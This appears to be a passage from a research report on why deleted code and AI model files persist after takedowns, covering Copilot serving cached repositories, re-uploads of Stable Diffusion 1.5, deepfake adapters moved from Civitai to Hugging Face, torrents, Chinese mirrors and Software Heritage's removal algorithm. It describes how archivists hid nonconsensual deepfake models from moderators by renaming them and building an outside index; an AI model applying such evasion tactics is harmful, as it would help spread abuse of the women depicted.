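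Other researchers have used slow mirrors to recover evidence. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) describes a search of 5 mirrors of npm, 12 of PyPI and 6 of RubyGems, the registry for the language Ruby, for malware that the registries had already removed. Using these and other sources, the researchers obtained the files for 9,141 of 23,730 known malicious packages. They could not find the other 61%, even though they searched by name and version.

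### Search engines and AI assistants

Search engines also keep copies of public pages, without waiting for a user to request them. In 2024 the security company Lasso noticed that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, could return content from one of Lasso's private GitHub repositories. The repository had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored its pages then. Copilot drew on Bing's copy, so it could still return the content after the repository became private.

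Lasso (2025) then looked for other repositories in the same position. A copy of its research post in the AI Incident Database gives the total as 20,580 repositories, some private and some deleted, affecting 16,290 organisations. They contained more than 300 passwords, keys and other secrets. Copilot returned material that Bing had collected while the repositories were public, although the phrase "private GitHub repositories" in Lasso's announcement could suggest that Copilot had broken into them.

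Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024, and Microsoft rated it as low severity. In January 2025, Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache. People could no longer open the stored pages themselves, but this does not show that Microsoft erased them. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reported that the material was still available through Copilot after the change.

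Lasso's co-founder Ophir Dror said companies should assume that anything public even for a moment becomes "permanently accessible". Lasso sells products that address this risk, and its findings don't show that copies are permanent, since an operator can delete a cached page or let it expire. They do show that an owner who checks only GitHub and ordinary search results can miss a copy that an assistant can still use. Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace their exposed keys.

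## Model files that returned after deletion from Hugging Face

On 29 August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Within nine days, another account was offering the model on the same site, and that copy's page later showed 2.36 million downloads. People who already had the file uploaded it again, without needing a cache or an archive.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

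Runway described the deletion as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company had also come under some pressure after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION, a database used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. David Thiel, who wrote the report, wanted the affected models withdrawn from distribution. A few days before the deletion, a researcher at Berkeley had asked Runway why the model was still public.

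Stability AI, another company involved in Stable Diffusion, had earlier asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page for the model, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed and closed the matter when Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request.

Programs usually request a model from the hub by account and model name, in this case runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. Programs that relied on this address failed when it stopped working, even though the same file was soon available at another address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned users of a dependent model to switch. A month after the deletion, CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed correcting the sample code for a ByteDance model in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*.

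Users could fix the error by changing one line, but only if they knew that Runway had deleted the repository. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought the error page meant a licence problem and asked Hugging Face to reset the account's permissions. Another user explained the deletion and gave the address of a re-upload.

That re-upload belongs to a community account with one member. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* lists the account's interest as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models" and dates the last change to the main file to 7 September 2024. The account also hosts a companion model that fills in parts of an image and has 476,000 downloads.

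Comfy-Org, which publishes model files for the image program ComfyUI, keeps a separate archive copy for uses such as testing old models. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* identifies one file as "the exact original hash-identical model" that Runway uploaded. Anyone who recorded the hash of Runway's file before the deletion can check this without trusting Comfy-Org. A second file in the same repository stores the model at lower numerical precision and has an added header. It produces nearly the same images, but a blocklist with only the original's hash would miss it.

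Other users have since duplicated these copies. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* posted by flishh still carries a notice that the repository is a mirror of Runway's. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* repeats Comfy-Org's description word for word, including the sentence about Runway taking down the original.

Hugging Face had little reason to interfere, because Runway had voluntarily withdrawn its own page and the model's licence lets other people redistribute it. The deletion worked if Runway wanted to stop being responsible for an old model, but it almost immediately failed to take the model out of circulation, which is what Thiel wanted.

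### Microsoft's Mage-Flow

Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a family of image models, on Hugging Face on 22 July 2026, but it later disappeared from the hub. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* is a re-upload of one of the models from a copy downloaded around 30 July. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an automated summary from Daily News, reports that several official pages returned errors. Both sources are thin, but they agree that the pages disappeared, and neither explains why Microsoft withdrew the models.

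M-vdBerg's page includes the original documentation, the MIT licence and a list of SHA-256 hashes. M-vdBerg offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks, but this is largely a courtesy because the licence allows redistribution.

The hashes are weaker evidence here than they were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They show whether a file has changed since M-vdBerg listed it, but they can show that it matches Microsoft's file only if someone else recorded Microsoft's hash while the original was online. The field for the original commit still contains the template's placeholder, "if you have it". None of this suggests that the copy is false, but users have to rely more on M-vdBerg's listing.

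Other versions were available too. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers the model repackaged for ComfyUI, and the Daily News summary mentions compressed conversions by other users.

Some volunteers copy models before anyone deletes them. One account, shown on Hugging Face's *backups* page, has 15 models, including a DeepSeek model with 685 billion parameters. Its description includes a request that Hugging Face not delete the account, because the hub's shared storage means the copies "shouldn't use up additional storage". This is probably right for exact copies, since the hub stores identical chunks once. But a backup on the same host protects a model only from deletion by its publisher, since Hugging Face could still delete both the original and the backup.

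Few users seem to worry about losing a model they depend on. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 9.5% of people who use models put dependence on unmaintained earlier models among their top three concerns, compared with 22% of people who publish models.

### Compressed copies on other accounts and sites

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unusually famous, so its return is weak evidence about ordinary models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models whose publishers had removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, about 2.4 per original. One publisher's 192 models accounted for roughly 1,800 of the compressed versions, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged just under two.

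Most people who compress models did not make them, so the compressed versions stay online under other accounts if a maker's account disappears. The compressed files have different hashes from the original, so finding them requires file names, descriptions or a comparison of the weights.

Copying is more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions, so a host could remove many copies by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 versions, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that those files persist as copies elsewhere. This is plausible, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many it found again.

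Copies of a model on another company's site need a separate takedown. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious contents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still live on Ollama, a separate service from which people download models to run on their own machines.

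### Models of real people removed from Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share models for making images. Most of its files are adapters, small files that adjust a larger image model to produce a particular style, object or person. An adapter works only with a compatible model. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found that 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters, about 15%, were flagged as imitating a real person. They identified 8,243 of the people by using language models to match file names to public figures.

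*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face together, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of these models, 96% depicted women. Some depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, who are unlikely to have lawyers or publicists watching for misuse.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the policy would remove all 35,000 models in the study from the site. It could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

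Civitai promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" to save their work before deleting it. The notice also gave other people time to copy the models. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month, and the announcement sped up the effort. They downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some with software that handled many files at once.

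In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models and that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. The deletion total is higher than either research count, perhaps because it includes later uploads or models that Civitai hadn't flagged. About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore returned on Hugging Face alone within about two months. The true share could be lower, because Civitai may have deleted more than 50,000 models, or higher, because 404 Media could find only copies that the archivists had listed.

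### The index that made the copies usable

Many of the models re-uploaded to Hugging Face had names such as "LORA" (a common type of adapter) or "Test model". Searching the hub for a celebrity's name would not find them, and their pages did not show whose face they produced. Thousands of files therefore remained on the hub, but almost nobody could use them for their original purpose.

The archivists built a separate website, outside the control of Hugging Face's moderators, that supplied the labels the uploaders had removed. A visitor could enter a model's old name, its former Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash, and the site would display the name, sample images and a link to one or more copies on Hugging Face.

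Hugging Face could break the links by deleting the files, but the archivists could upload them again and update the index. Removing the index would leave the files in place but make most of them very hard to find. This might be temporary, because a list of names, hashes and addresses is far smaller than the models, and anyone with a copy could publish it again.

The same information can help moderators. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models' names, old addresses and hashes, which the reporter used to search the index. Hugging Face could compare the spreadsheet with the hashes it already stores for large files and find exact copies, even if they had been renamed, without visiting the index or generating any images.

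Such a check would miss any file an uploader had altered, and someone would have to keep the list up to date. It would still have been a good first step in July 2025, when the archivists were trying to preserve the originals and so had little reason to change them. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about how it planned to moderate the models.

### What Hugging Face removed

More than a week after that report, the models were still online. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens that could be identified without an index because their file names were openly sexual. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses, the company removed some but not all of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said the company was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people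 to report what they found.

Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that by June 2026 most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, but some or all of their content had disappeared. Hugging Face had also removed one of the worst models Transformer had found, which was of an actress with a teenage appearance. But one user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress, and many other tools targeted well-known women in entertainment.

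Hugging Face thus removed a lot of material without closing the accounts that had supplied it. Neither investigation counted how many of the 5,000 models from 2025 remained, so their findings are not enough to calculate a removal rate.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models that imitate real people. A model of a politician, for instance, could be used for satire. Moderators can easily judge an adapter whose file name states a pornographic purpose, but they have almost nothing to judge when it is called "Test model" and has no description or sample images. By renaming the files, the uploaders hid them from searches and removed much of the evidence that they broke the rules.

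Hugging Face's stated principles go further than the rule. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the policy addresses consent to "how people's identities and expressions are represented". Applied literally, this would cover a model of someone's face before anyone used it to make an image.

Much of the enforcement depends on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which would be unpleasant for someone who has just found a sexual model of herself. Users can also report privately by email. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, flagged a hosted app after a private report and offered to reinstate it once its owner had removed the offending images or added safeguards.

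ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* describes a copyright procedure with notices and counter-notices, much like GitHub's. The procedure seldom helps people depicted by a model, because they usually own no copyright in it, though laws on intimate images may help them.

Hugging Face has also enforced its rules unevenly in other areas. In an earlier case, 404 Media found in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* that the hub had removed models imitating the Chinese president's voice but kept similar ones of the American president. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model advertised for offensive cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same creator still had other models there with their safeguards removed, and that other accounts were advertising models for attacks.

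In July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how many tools for making nonconsensual intimate images it had identified and how many it had removed. Her letter, released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), mainly concerned Spaces, apps that run on the hub. Hugging Face had reportedly said that it was technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week after the letter, AI Forensics, which published *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), announced a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and found some that could produce such images.

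Whether or not the objection holds for Spaces, it doesn't apply to the re-uploaded Civitai files, because comparing stored hashes with a list involves no prompts or outputs. The hubs are also a sensible place to look. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that thousands of people modify video models and millions use them, but only tens of sites distribute them.

### Torrents that "can never be taken down"

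Several indexes now offer model files as torrents, which people download from one another instead of from one company. Worries about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face have increased interest in torrents, according to Daily News' *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*, another automated summary. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to models "that can never be taken down".

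Torrent software divides a file into pieces and records a hash for each one. A short link identifies the whole collection. The downloader's program uses the link to find people who have the pieces, fetches pieces from several of them at once and checks each piece against its hash. Someone who keeps sharing the complete file is called a seeder.

The link identifies the file but contains none of it, so if the last seeder stops, a new download can finish only if the people with partial copies have every piece between them. Sharing takes disk space and internet capacity, and many people stop once they have what they want. A popular file keeps attracting new downloaders, some of whom stay to share it, but an unpopular file has no one to replace its few seeders when they lose interest, change computers or run out of space.

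If each seeder has an even chance of stopping within a year, independently of the others, and nobody new joins, a file with one seeder has a 50% chance of disappearing in that time. With nine seeders, the chance is about 0.2%. Real seeders are less independent, since one person may run several, but the example shows how much the first few reduce the risk.

Pirate Face's own list from September 2026 shows how few there can be:

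| Model | Size | Seeders | Downloads listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 | 497,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 | 7.3 million |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 | 252 million |
| laya | 843 MB | 9 | 0 |

These come from the site's list of trending models, none of which had more than nine seeders. An illustration elsewhere on the page shows a deleted model with 1,240 seeders.

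The low number of seeders matters little for now, because people using the torrents can also download files directly from Hugging Face. That option probably keeps the number low, since nobody else has to share the model. If Hugging Face deletes the model, the seeders become the only source. Daily News' *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution* describes a similar arrangement at another index, which uses ordinary web downloads for speed before relying on other users. Pirate Face also accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, so it can't restore one that disappeared before anyone made a torrent of it.

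No single company can delete a file from every seeder's machine, and removing a link from one index doesn't stop people who already have the file from sharing it. The claim that nobody can take these files down is true only in this narrow sense. A torrent with one seeder becomes unavailable if that person stops sharing, which they may do without receiving any complaint, especially when the model is as large as 765 GB.

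### Keeping a model and keeping a likeness

One reason to preserve a withdrawn model is that researchers need the same weights to repeat an experiment, since a newer model will give different results. Another is that software built around the old model may not work properly with its successor. People were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 in large numbers when Comfy-Org archived it, although it was several generations out of date.

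These reasons are much weaker for an adapter that imitates a private person or a minor celebrity. Wagner and Cetinic describe consequences of sexual deepfakes that range from a nuisance to suicide and murder, depending on the victim's circumstances. Each public copy lets more people make new images, and many of those depicted can't afford to have the images removed.

Research on the adapters doesn't require public copies either. Wagner and Cetinic downloaded some files to study how their makers had trained them, but much of their analysis used names, tags and download counts. A closed collection would give approved researchers the files without offering them to everyone else.

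An adapter needs a larger base model to run. In January 2025, more than half of Civitai's 30 most-downloaded adapters, which were mostly for general styles and effects, worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Removing every copy of that model would disable the adapters of real people built for it, but it would also break much lawful software, and users could train new adapters for other models. Removing an adapter of one person would have almost no effect on other users. Hosts therefore have a much stronger case for searching out re-uploads of these adapters than re-uploads of the base model.

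## Chinese mirrors of Hugging Face and GitHub

The Chinese government blocks Hugging Face, so many developers in China get their models from one of several services that offer the same files. Some appear to pass each request on to Hugging Face, so a model deleted there should disappear from them too. Others keep their own copies, which a deletion on Hugging Face doesn't affect.

### Why developers in China use copies

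Hugging Face was trying to attract Chinese users before the block. ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* reports that the company opened a WeChat account in November 2022, started a volunteer-run blog in Chinese in April 2023 and appointed a head for China. On 8 May 2023, a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu wrote that the hub was unreachable. Access soon returned, but it had stopped again by 12 September.

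Hugging Face confirmed the block in October. In *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, Matsakis (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now". The reason is unclear, but Matsakis points to rules that took effect that August and require companies to register their AI services and follow content restrictions. In a later forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, users reported that the address for apps hosted on Hugging Face was also unreachable, though they had no formal measurements.

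China has also blocked GitHub, or parts of it, but access keeps being restored. Matsakis thinks this is because many Chinese programmers couldn't do their jobs without it. A Chinese copy of a GitHub repository is therefore useful mostly when the connection to GitHub is unreliable, while a copy of a Hugging Face model replaces something people in China can't normally reach.

| Service | How files get there | Who can remove a file |
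|---|---|---|
| HF-Mirror | It appears to fetch them from Hugging Face on request | Hugging Face, unless the mirror has stored a copy |
| ModelScope | Users upload them to ModelScope accounts | The account holder or ModelScope |
| Gitee and GitCode | Users upload them or import them from other hosts | The account holder or the host |

### HF-Mirror and requests passed on to Hugging Face

HF-Mirror covers all of Hugging Face's main site. Its operator describes it as a public-interest project to help developers in China download models and datasets quickly, and asks for donations. Users can download from the mirror by changing one setting in Hugging Face's own download software, and model names stay the same.

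Some publishers on Hugging Face require people to apply before downloading a model. HF-Mirror doesn't accept logins, so users apply on Hugging Face, get an access token there (a password for programs) and use it to download through the mirror. The operator doesn't explain on the front page how the mirror works, but it probably passes the token on to Hugging Face, since presumably only Hugging Face can check whether it is valid.

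padeoe's *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录*, the operator's notes on several software bugs, shows how users can upload files through the mirror to their own Hugging Face accounts. This is further evidence that the mirror does more than store old copies.

If HF-Mirror does fetch files afresh, a deletion on Hugging Face takes effect on the mirror without a separate request. The main uncertainty is whether the mirror also caches files. Caching the most popular models would save a lot of international traffic, but the mirror could then keep serving a deleted model for some time. On the front page, the operator doesn't mention caching or deletion, or explain who may request a removal or which country's law applies, so someone who found a deleted model there would first have to work out whom to contact.

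Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站* (Hugging Face mirror site) is a second mirror of Hugging Face. Sufy calls it a content delivery network (CDN), which usually means a group of servers that store copies close to users. Sufy therefore quite likely keeps temporary copies, and how long they last would depend on how it has set up its servers.

Hugging Face has some influence over mirrors of this kind because they depend on its software. padeoe found that new versions of the software had broken uploads and some dataset downloads through HF-Mirror, and worried that Hugging Face had little reason to fix the bugs because it had stopped promoting the setting that mirrors rely on. Hugging Face did fix them, but a mirror that needs Hugging Face to answer every request is still much more vulnerable than a hub with its own files.

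### ModelScope and copies between hubs

ModelScope, run by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is a separate hub with its own accounts and uploads. It opened in November 2022, before the first reports of the block. Its founder said at a conference that by 30 June 2025 it hosted more than 70,000 models and served 16 million developers (Li, 2025).

Many publishers upload the same model to both ModelScope and Hugging Face. *Supported models and datasets*, part of the documentation for the model-training tool Swift, lists the two addresses side by side. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have the same account and model names on both sites. The uploads are separate, so a publisher who wants to withdraw a model has to delete it from each site. If someone else made the ModelScope copy, as 42ailab did with its compressed DeepSeek model, the publisher can't delete it and has to ask the uploader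 or ModelScope to do so.

A list like Swift's would help someone look for the second copy, although matching names don't prove that the files match. In August 2024, ModelScope (2024) announced that users could rename a model or transfer it to another owner, so a copy may no longer be at the address in an old list.

Hashes are more reliable for finding exact copies. ModelScope publishes a SHA-256 hash for each file in at least some repositories, and Hugging Face also uses SHA-256 for large files. When one hub removes a model, its staff could therefore send the hashes to the other hub, which could search for matching files.

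*RapidOCR model mirror* (DjB314, 2026) describes a Hugging Face copy of ModelScope's files for RapidOCR, a program that reads text in images. DjB314 checked the 302 files, about 3.6 GB in total, against ModelScope's list of hashes. DjB314 made the copy so that other software could download the models from Hugging Face instead of ModelScope, so there is demand for copies on Hugging Face as well as on Chinese sites.

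DjB314 promises to update the copy when RapidOCR's developers release a new version, but doesn't say what will happen if they delete the original. Each version has its own folder, so older versions may well stay online beside newer ones. The licence allows redistribution, and DjB314 would have no obvious duty to delete the copy if the original were deleted. As with Mage-Flow, users could confirm that the copy was genuine after a deletion only if someone had saved the official hashes.

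### Gitee's imported copies

Gitee is a Chinese code host similar to GitHub that also offers models. It has a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway deleted from Hugging Face. Neither Runway nor Hugging Face can delete Gitee's copy, and because the model has a permissive licence, Runway's decision to retire it wouldn't by itself give Gitee a legal reason to delete it.

Gitee also has a copy of GitHub's public record of government takedowns. If GitHub's own record became unavailable, readers could still use the copy to learn what GitHub had restricted and why. They couldn't use it to restore any code, because it contains only the requests that governments sent to GitHub, not the repositories they wanted blocked.

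Individual users make many of the imports. aaronchan037's *Clone Mirror* describes an automated job that copies a few foreign repositories to Gitee, most of them every Monday. Owners who consider this an infringement can complain publicly on the project's page or by email, but only if they know that the copy exists. If an owner deleted the original without contacting aaronchan037, the job would have nothing new to fetch and the last copy would probably stay on Gitee.

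Gitee can close an account after two years without activity, according to *Software Collaborative Development Platform*, an undated forum summary of Gitee's terms, so an abandoned copy of a deleted repository might eventually disappear. But uploading code counts as activity, so weekly updates to one repository would keep the whole account open, including any copies of deleted repositories in it.

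The summary also mentions disclaimers about court orders and government takedowns, and a limit of 1 GB per repository. Most large models would exceed that limit, so the summary is probably out of date or covers only Gitee's code hosting. It is weak evidence of how Gitee would handle a removal request today.

Some mirrors of GitHub routinely discard old material. USTC's *GitHub Release* describes a Chinese university's mirror of releases, the packaged versions of programs that developers publish for download. The mirror keeps only the newest release of most listed projects. A faulty release should therefore disappear from the mirror once the developer publishes a replacement, without anyone asking the university to remove it.

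### GitCode's removal rules

The *Terms of Service* (2025) of GitCode, another Chinese code host, allow a user to import a repository from another site by giving its address. GitCode copies only the default branch unless the user asks for all branches, so an imported copy may be incomplete. Anyone who makes an import public must have the right to do so, and GitCode may delete the copy if it is unlawful or infringes someone's rights.

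GitCode can delete anything it believes breaks the law or its own rules, without the user's consent. Chinese law governs the terms, and unresolved disputes go to a court in Chongqing. A formal legal notice must be in writing, and email doesn't count. This is a much bigger obstacle for a programmer abroad who has found an unwanted copy than for a company with lawyers in China. The terms don't specify who may request a removal and have no equivalent of GitHub's counter notice.

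GitCode promises a more thorough deletion to users who close their accounts. It says it will erase their projects from its own site and from AtomGit, a platform it is merging with, and warns that nobody can recover them. However, users also give GitCode and partners such as Huawei Cloud permanent permission to store and back up their content to run the service. GitCode doesn't say whether closing an account also deletes those backups.

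These rules assume that a user chose to put the code on GitCode. In *严正声明* ("Solemn Statement"), the developer ssp97 complains that GitCode copied several active repositories from their GitHub account without asking, including discussions and proposed changes, and published them under the name ssp97. The developer found out from other programmers and refused to take responsibility for anything posted there. This is only one side of the dispute, but it shows why such copies can be a problem. People can't ask for the removal of copies they don't know about, and visitors may assume that the original author runs them.

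GitCode also lets users keep a copy synchronized with a repository on GitHub or Gitee, according to GitCode's *Repository Mirroring*. One option makes each update overwrite every branch of the copy, including any changes made on GitCode, and turning it off gives those changes more protection.

GitCode doesn't explain what happens to a copy when the original disappears. Most likely, the next update fails and the copy stays unchanged. If so, deleting a repository immediately would leave any unwanted files in its copies. The owner could instead remove the files, wait for the copies to update, and then delete the repository, though the old commits might remain in GitCode's storage, as they can on GitHub.

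GitCode can also automatically copy a repository's contents to as many as five repositories on GitHub or Gitee, and each copy may have to be removed separately.

### Software that chooses the hub

People who download models often don't choose the hub themselves. Xinference, a program for running models, normally uses Hugging Face. According to its *Download Sources*, it switches to ModelScope if the computer's language is set to Simplified Chinese, so two people can get the same model from different companies.

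If Hugging Face removes a model that is still on ModelScope, someone who checks the removal with Xinference on a computer set to English gets an error and may conclude that the model is gone. A user whose computer is set to Simplified Chinese can still download it, because Xinference then uses ModelScope and never contacts Hugging Face. Not every model is on both hubs, but for those that are, a check in one language is weak evidence that the model is unavailable.

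MindNLP, a toolkit for language models, downloads from HF-Mirror by default. Its *Use mirror to download models and datasets* lists other sources, including ModelScope and Gitee. If a model were deleted from Hugging Face and HF-Mirror removed it too, the download would fail, but the user could look for the model on another site.

Dragonfly, which distributes files among an organisation's computers, can download from either hub, but the user has to specify which. One machine fetches the model, and the others copy pieces from it and from each other. Madduri's *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* gives the example of a 130 GB model needed on 200 machines. Separate downloads would transfer 26 TB from the hub, while Dragonfly would transfer about 130 GB. The hub might therefore record a single download when 200 copies exist, and deleting the model from the hub later would remove none of them.

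### Different reasons for removing a model

Even if every host knew about every copy, they wouldn't all agree on what to remove. Hugging Face, for example, took down voice models of Xi Jinping, including one called "XiJinPing_Singing", but left similar ones of Joe Biden online. The removals became public in late 2023, a few weeks after the company confirmed that China had blocked it. 404 Media reported that a Hugging Face co-founder removed one model, saying that its political purpose broke the terms of the software behind it and that Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent.

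Both reasons seem to apply equally to the Biden models, so they don't explain the difference. The timing alone is weak evidence that Hugging Face wanted to please the Chinese government. Hugging Face relies heavily on complaints, and it may simply have received complaints about only one of the presidents.

A Chinese host could remove the same models for different reasons. GitCode prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or divide the country. Its staff could decide that a satirical model of Xi's voice broke those rules without considering whether he had consented to it.

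Cooperation across borders is more promising on copyright, because GitCode and GitHub both prohibit infringing material. But a company that found its leaked code on both sites would still have to complain to each separately, as Anthropic would with GitHub and Codeberg.

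## Software Heritage: removal from an archive and its mirrors

Software Heritage, the public archive of source code, has written rules for notifying the institutions that mirror its collection when it removes content. The archive tells them what it removed and why, but each institution decides whether to keep its own copy.

### What the archive collects

Software Heritage began in France in 2015, and Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science, is legally responsible for it. The archive's director, Di Cosmo (2026), reports in *Software Heritage Infrastructure for Open Science* that it held more than 28 billion files from over 430 million projects by March 2026. The number of projects has more than doubled since 2022.

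Software Heritage automatically lists the projects on more than 5,000 code hosts, package registries and similar sites, copies every version of every file and returns later for anything new. Nobody checks the material first. The archive aims to collect all public source code "without exception" and accepts that this will sometimes include illegal content.

Software Heritage's engineers designed the storage to grow and treated removal as an exception. Code hosts close when they lose users, and an archive that deleted whatever its sources deleted would lose the code too. Researchers cite archived code by its hash. Since 2019, Guix, a system for installing software, has fetched source code from the archive when the original site fails. Deleting an object in response to a complaint can therefore break a citation or build belonging to someone who had nothing to do with the complaint.

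Software Heritage holds very few large model files because it doesn't store anything over 100 MB, and most weights are far larger than that. It excludes files above the limit because they are unlikely to be source code and would strain its systems. The whole archive takes up about 3 petabytes, roughly the space of 1,900 copies of Kimi K3's weights. When the archive skips an oversized file, it can still record the file's identifier, so a visitor might learn that a repository once contained a model without being able to recover it.

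The limit applies to file size, regardless of content, and some of the repositories the archive collects aren't code. A small model such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, at 91 MB, would just fit if someone put it in an ordinary code repository, and an agent's notes would fit easily.

The archive also lacks code that disappeared from a host before archiving began there, so less popular hosts are probably underrepresented.

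### A request and its legal review

French law governs what the archive has to remove. Software Heritage's *Terms of use* refer to a June 2004 law that protects a host from liability for illegal material it doesn't know about. Once the host knows, it must promptly withdraw the material or block access to it. The terms don't define "promptly" as a number of days.

Software Heritage's *Content policy* requires a person requesting a removal to give their name, occupation, address, nationality, and date and place of birth. They must also give the exact location of the material, explain the legal grounds, and enclose their correspondence with the original author or explain why they couldn't make contact. This is reasonable for a company with a copyright claim, but it is a lot to ask of someone whose home address a stranger has published in a repository. That person would have to hand over more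 private details and perhaps write to the stranger.

French law has no equivalent of the American counter notice. Unlike GitHub's users, a programmer whose code the archive removes therefore has no set procedure for getting it back.

Software Heritage reviews removal requests more strictly than GitHub does. Its staff check the code's original licence and whether the code is still online, and may also look into who is asking. They are wary of people who published a program under an open licence, later switched to a closed one and now want the open version removed. They also watch for requests to delete code that somebody else wrote.

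While they decide, staff can also stop the archive from collecting the same address again.

### Finding what to delete

If the request succeeds, managers ask the technical staff to carry it out. Software Heritage's *How to process takedown requests* describes the work, which is mostly giving a repository's address to a removal program and confirming the result.

The program first lists everything below that address, including a snapshot (a record of the repository's branches) from each visit, the commits those branches lead to, and the folders and files in every commit. A fast index supplies much of the list, but it is only as recent as its last export, so the program also searches the main storage for anything added since.

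The program then checks each object for references from outside the list. According to Software Heritage's *Removal algorithm*, the program may delete an object only if everything that refers to it is also on the list. It works from the top down, because if a commit has to stay, so does everything in it.

olasd (2021), in *List all the objects that should be impacted by a given takedown*, gave the example of the GNU General Public License, whose text has to stay because other repositories share it.

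Suppose repository A has a single commit containing that licence and a leaked file. A consists of six objects: its address, snapshot, commit, folder and two files. Repository B is unrelated but includes the same licence. If staff remove A, the removal program finds that B's folder also refers to the licence, so it keeps the licence, leaving B intact, and deletes the other five objects, including the leaked file.

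If B is instead a fork of A and B's owner has added a commit, the new commit records the hash of A's commit. This is a reference from outside the list, so the program has to keep A's commit and everything in it, including the leaked file.

| Object in repository A | B shares only the licence | B is a fork of A |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Deleted | Deleted |
| Snapshot | Deleted | Deleted |
| Commit | Deleted | Kept |
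| Folder | Deleted | Kept |
| Leaked file | Deleted | Kept |
| Licence text | Kept | Kept |

In the fork case, a request that names only A removes little more than A's own entry, and visitors can still read the leaked file through B. Staff can avoid this by giving the program both addresses at once. The program then no longer counts references between A and B as outside references, so it removes the leaked file. The licence would stay, because many other repositories use it.

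Copyright owners thus have the same problem with forks here as on GitHub, but the archive is better able to help them. It can use a file's hash to find which repositories contain an exact copy, across all the sites it collects from and even in unrelated accounts. The staff instructions don't include this step. Under them, the number of objects found is "only informational", and the operator should go ahead if the program reports no errors. Unless staff look for forks on their own initiative, a removal can finish without errors and leave the disputed file online.

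The program can't remove a single file from a repository, because the rest of the history would no longer match its hashes. The engineers think they could later add a way to delete a file's contents and leave its entry in place. For now, staff can either hide the file or remove the whole project.

The archive keeps collecting repositories while a removal runs. At the end, the program checks whether any newly collected repository refers to anything just deleted. If one does, the program restores everything and the staff have to start again. A leak that people are still copying could therefore be awkward to remove, at least until staff include the new copies in the request.

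Staff can also stop the archive from collecting a repository again by putting it on a blocklist, which Software Heritage describes as a list of addresses. This works if the repository stays at the same address, but if someone uploads the same files to a new account, the archive can collect them from there. A list of hashes would catch exact copies at any address, but it would also catch copies of any harmless files that were in the deleted repository.

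### The encrypted recovery copy

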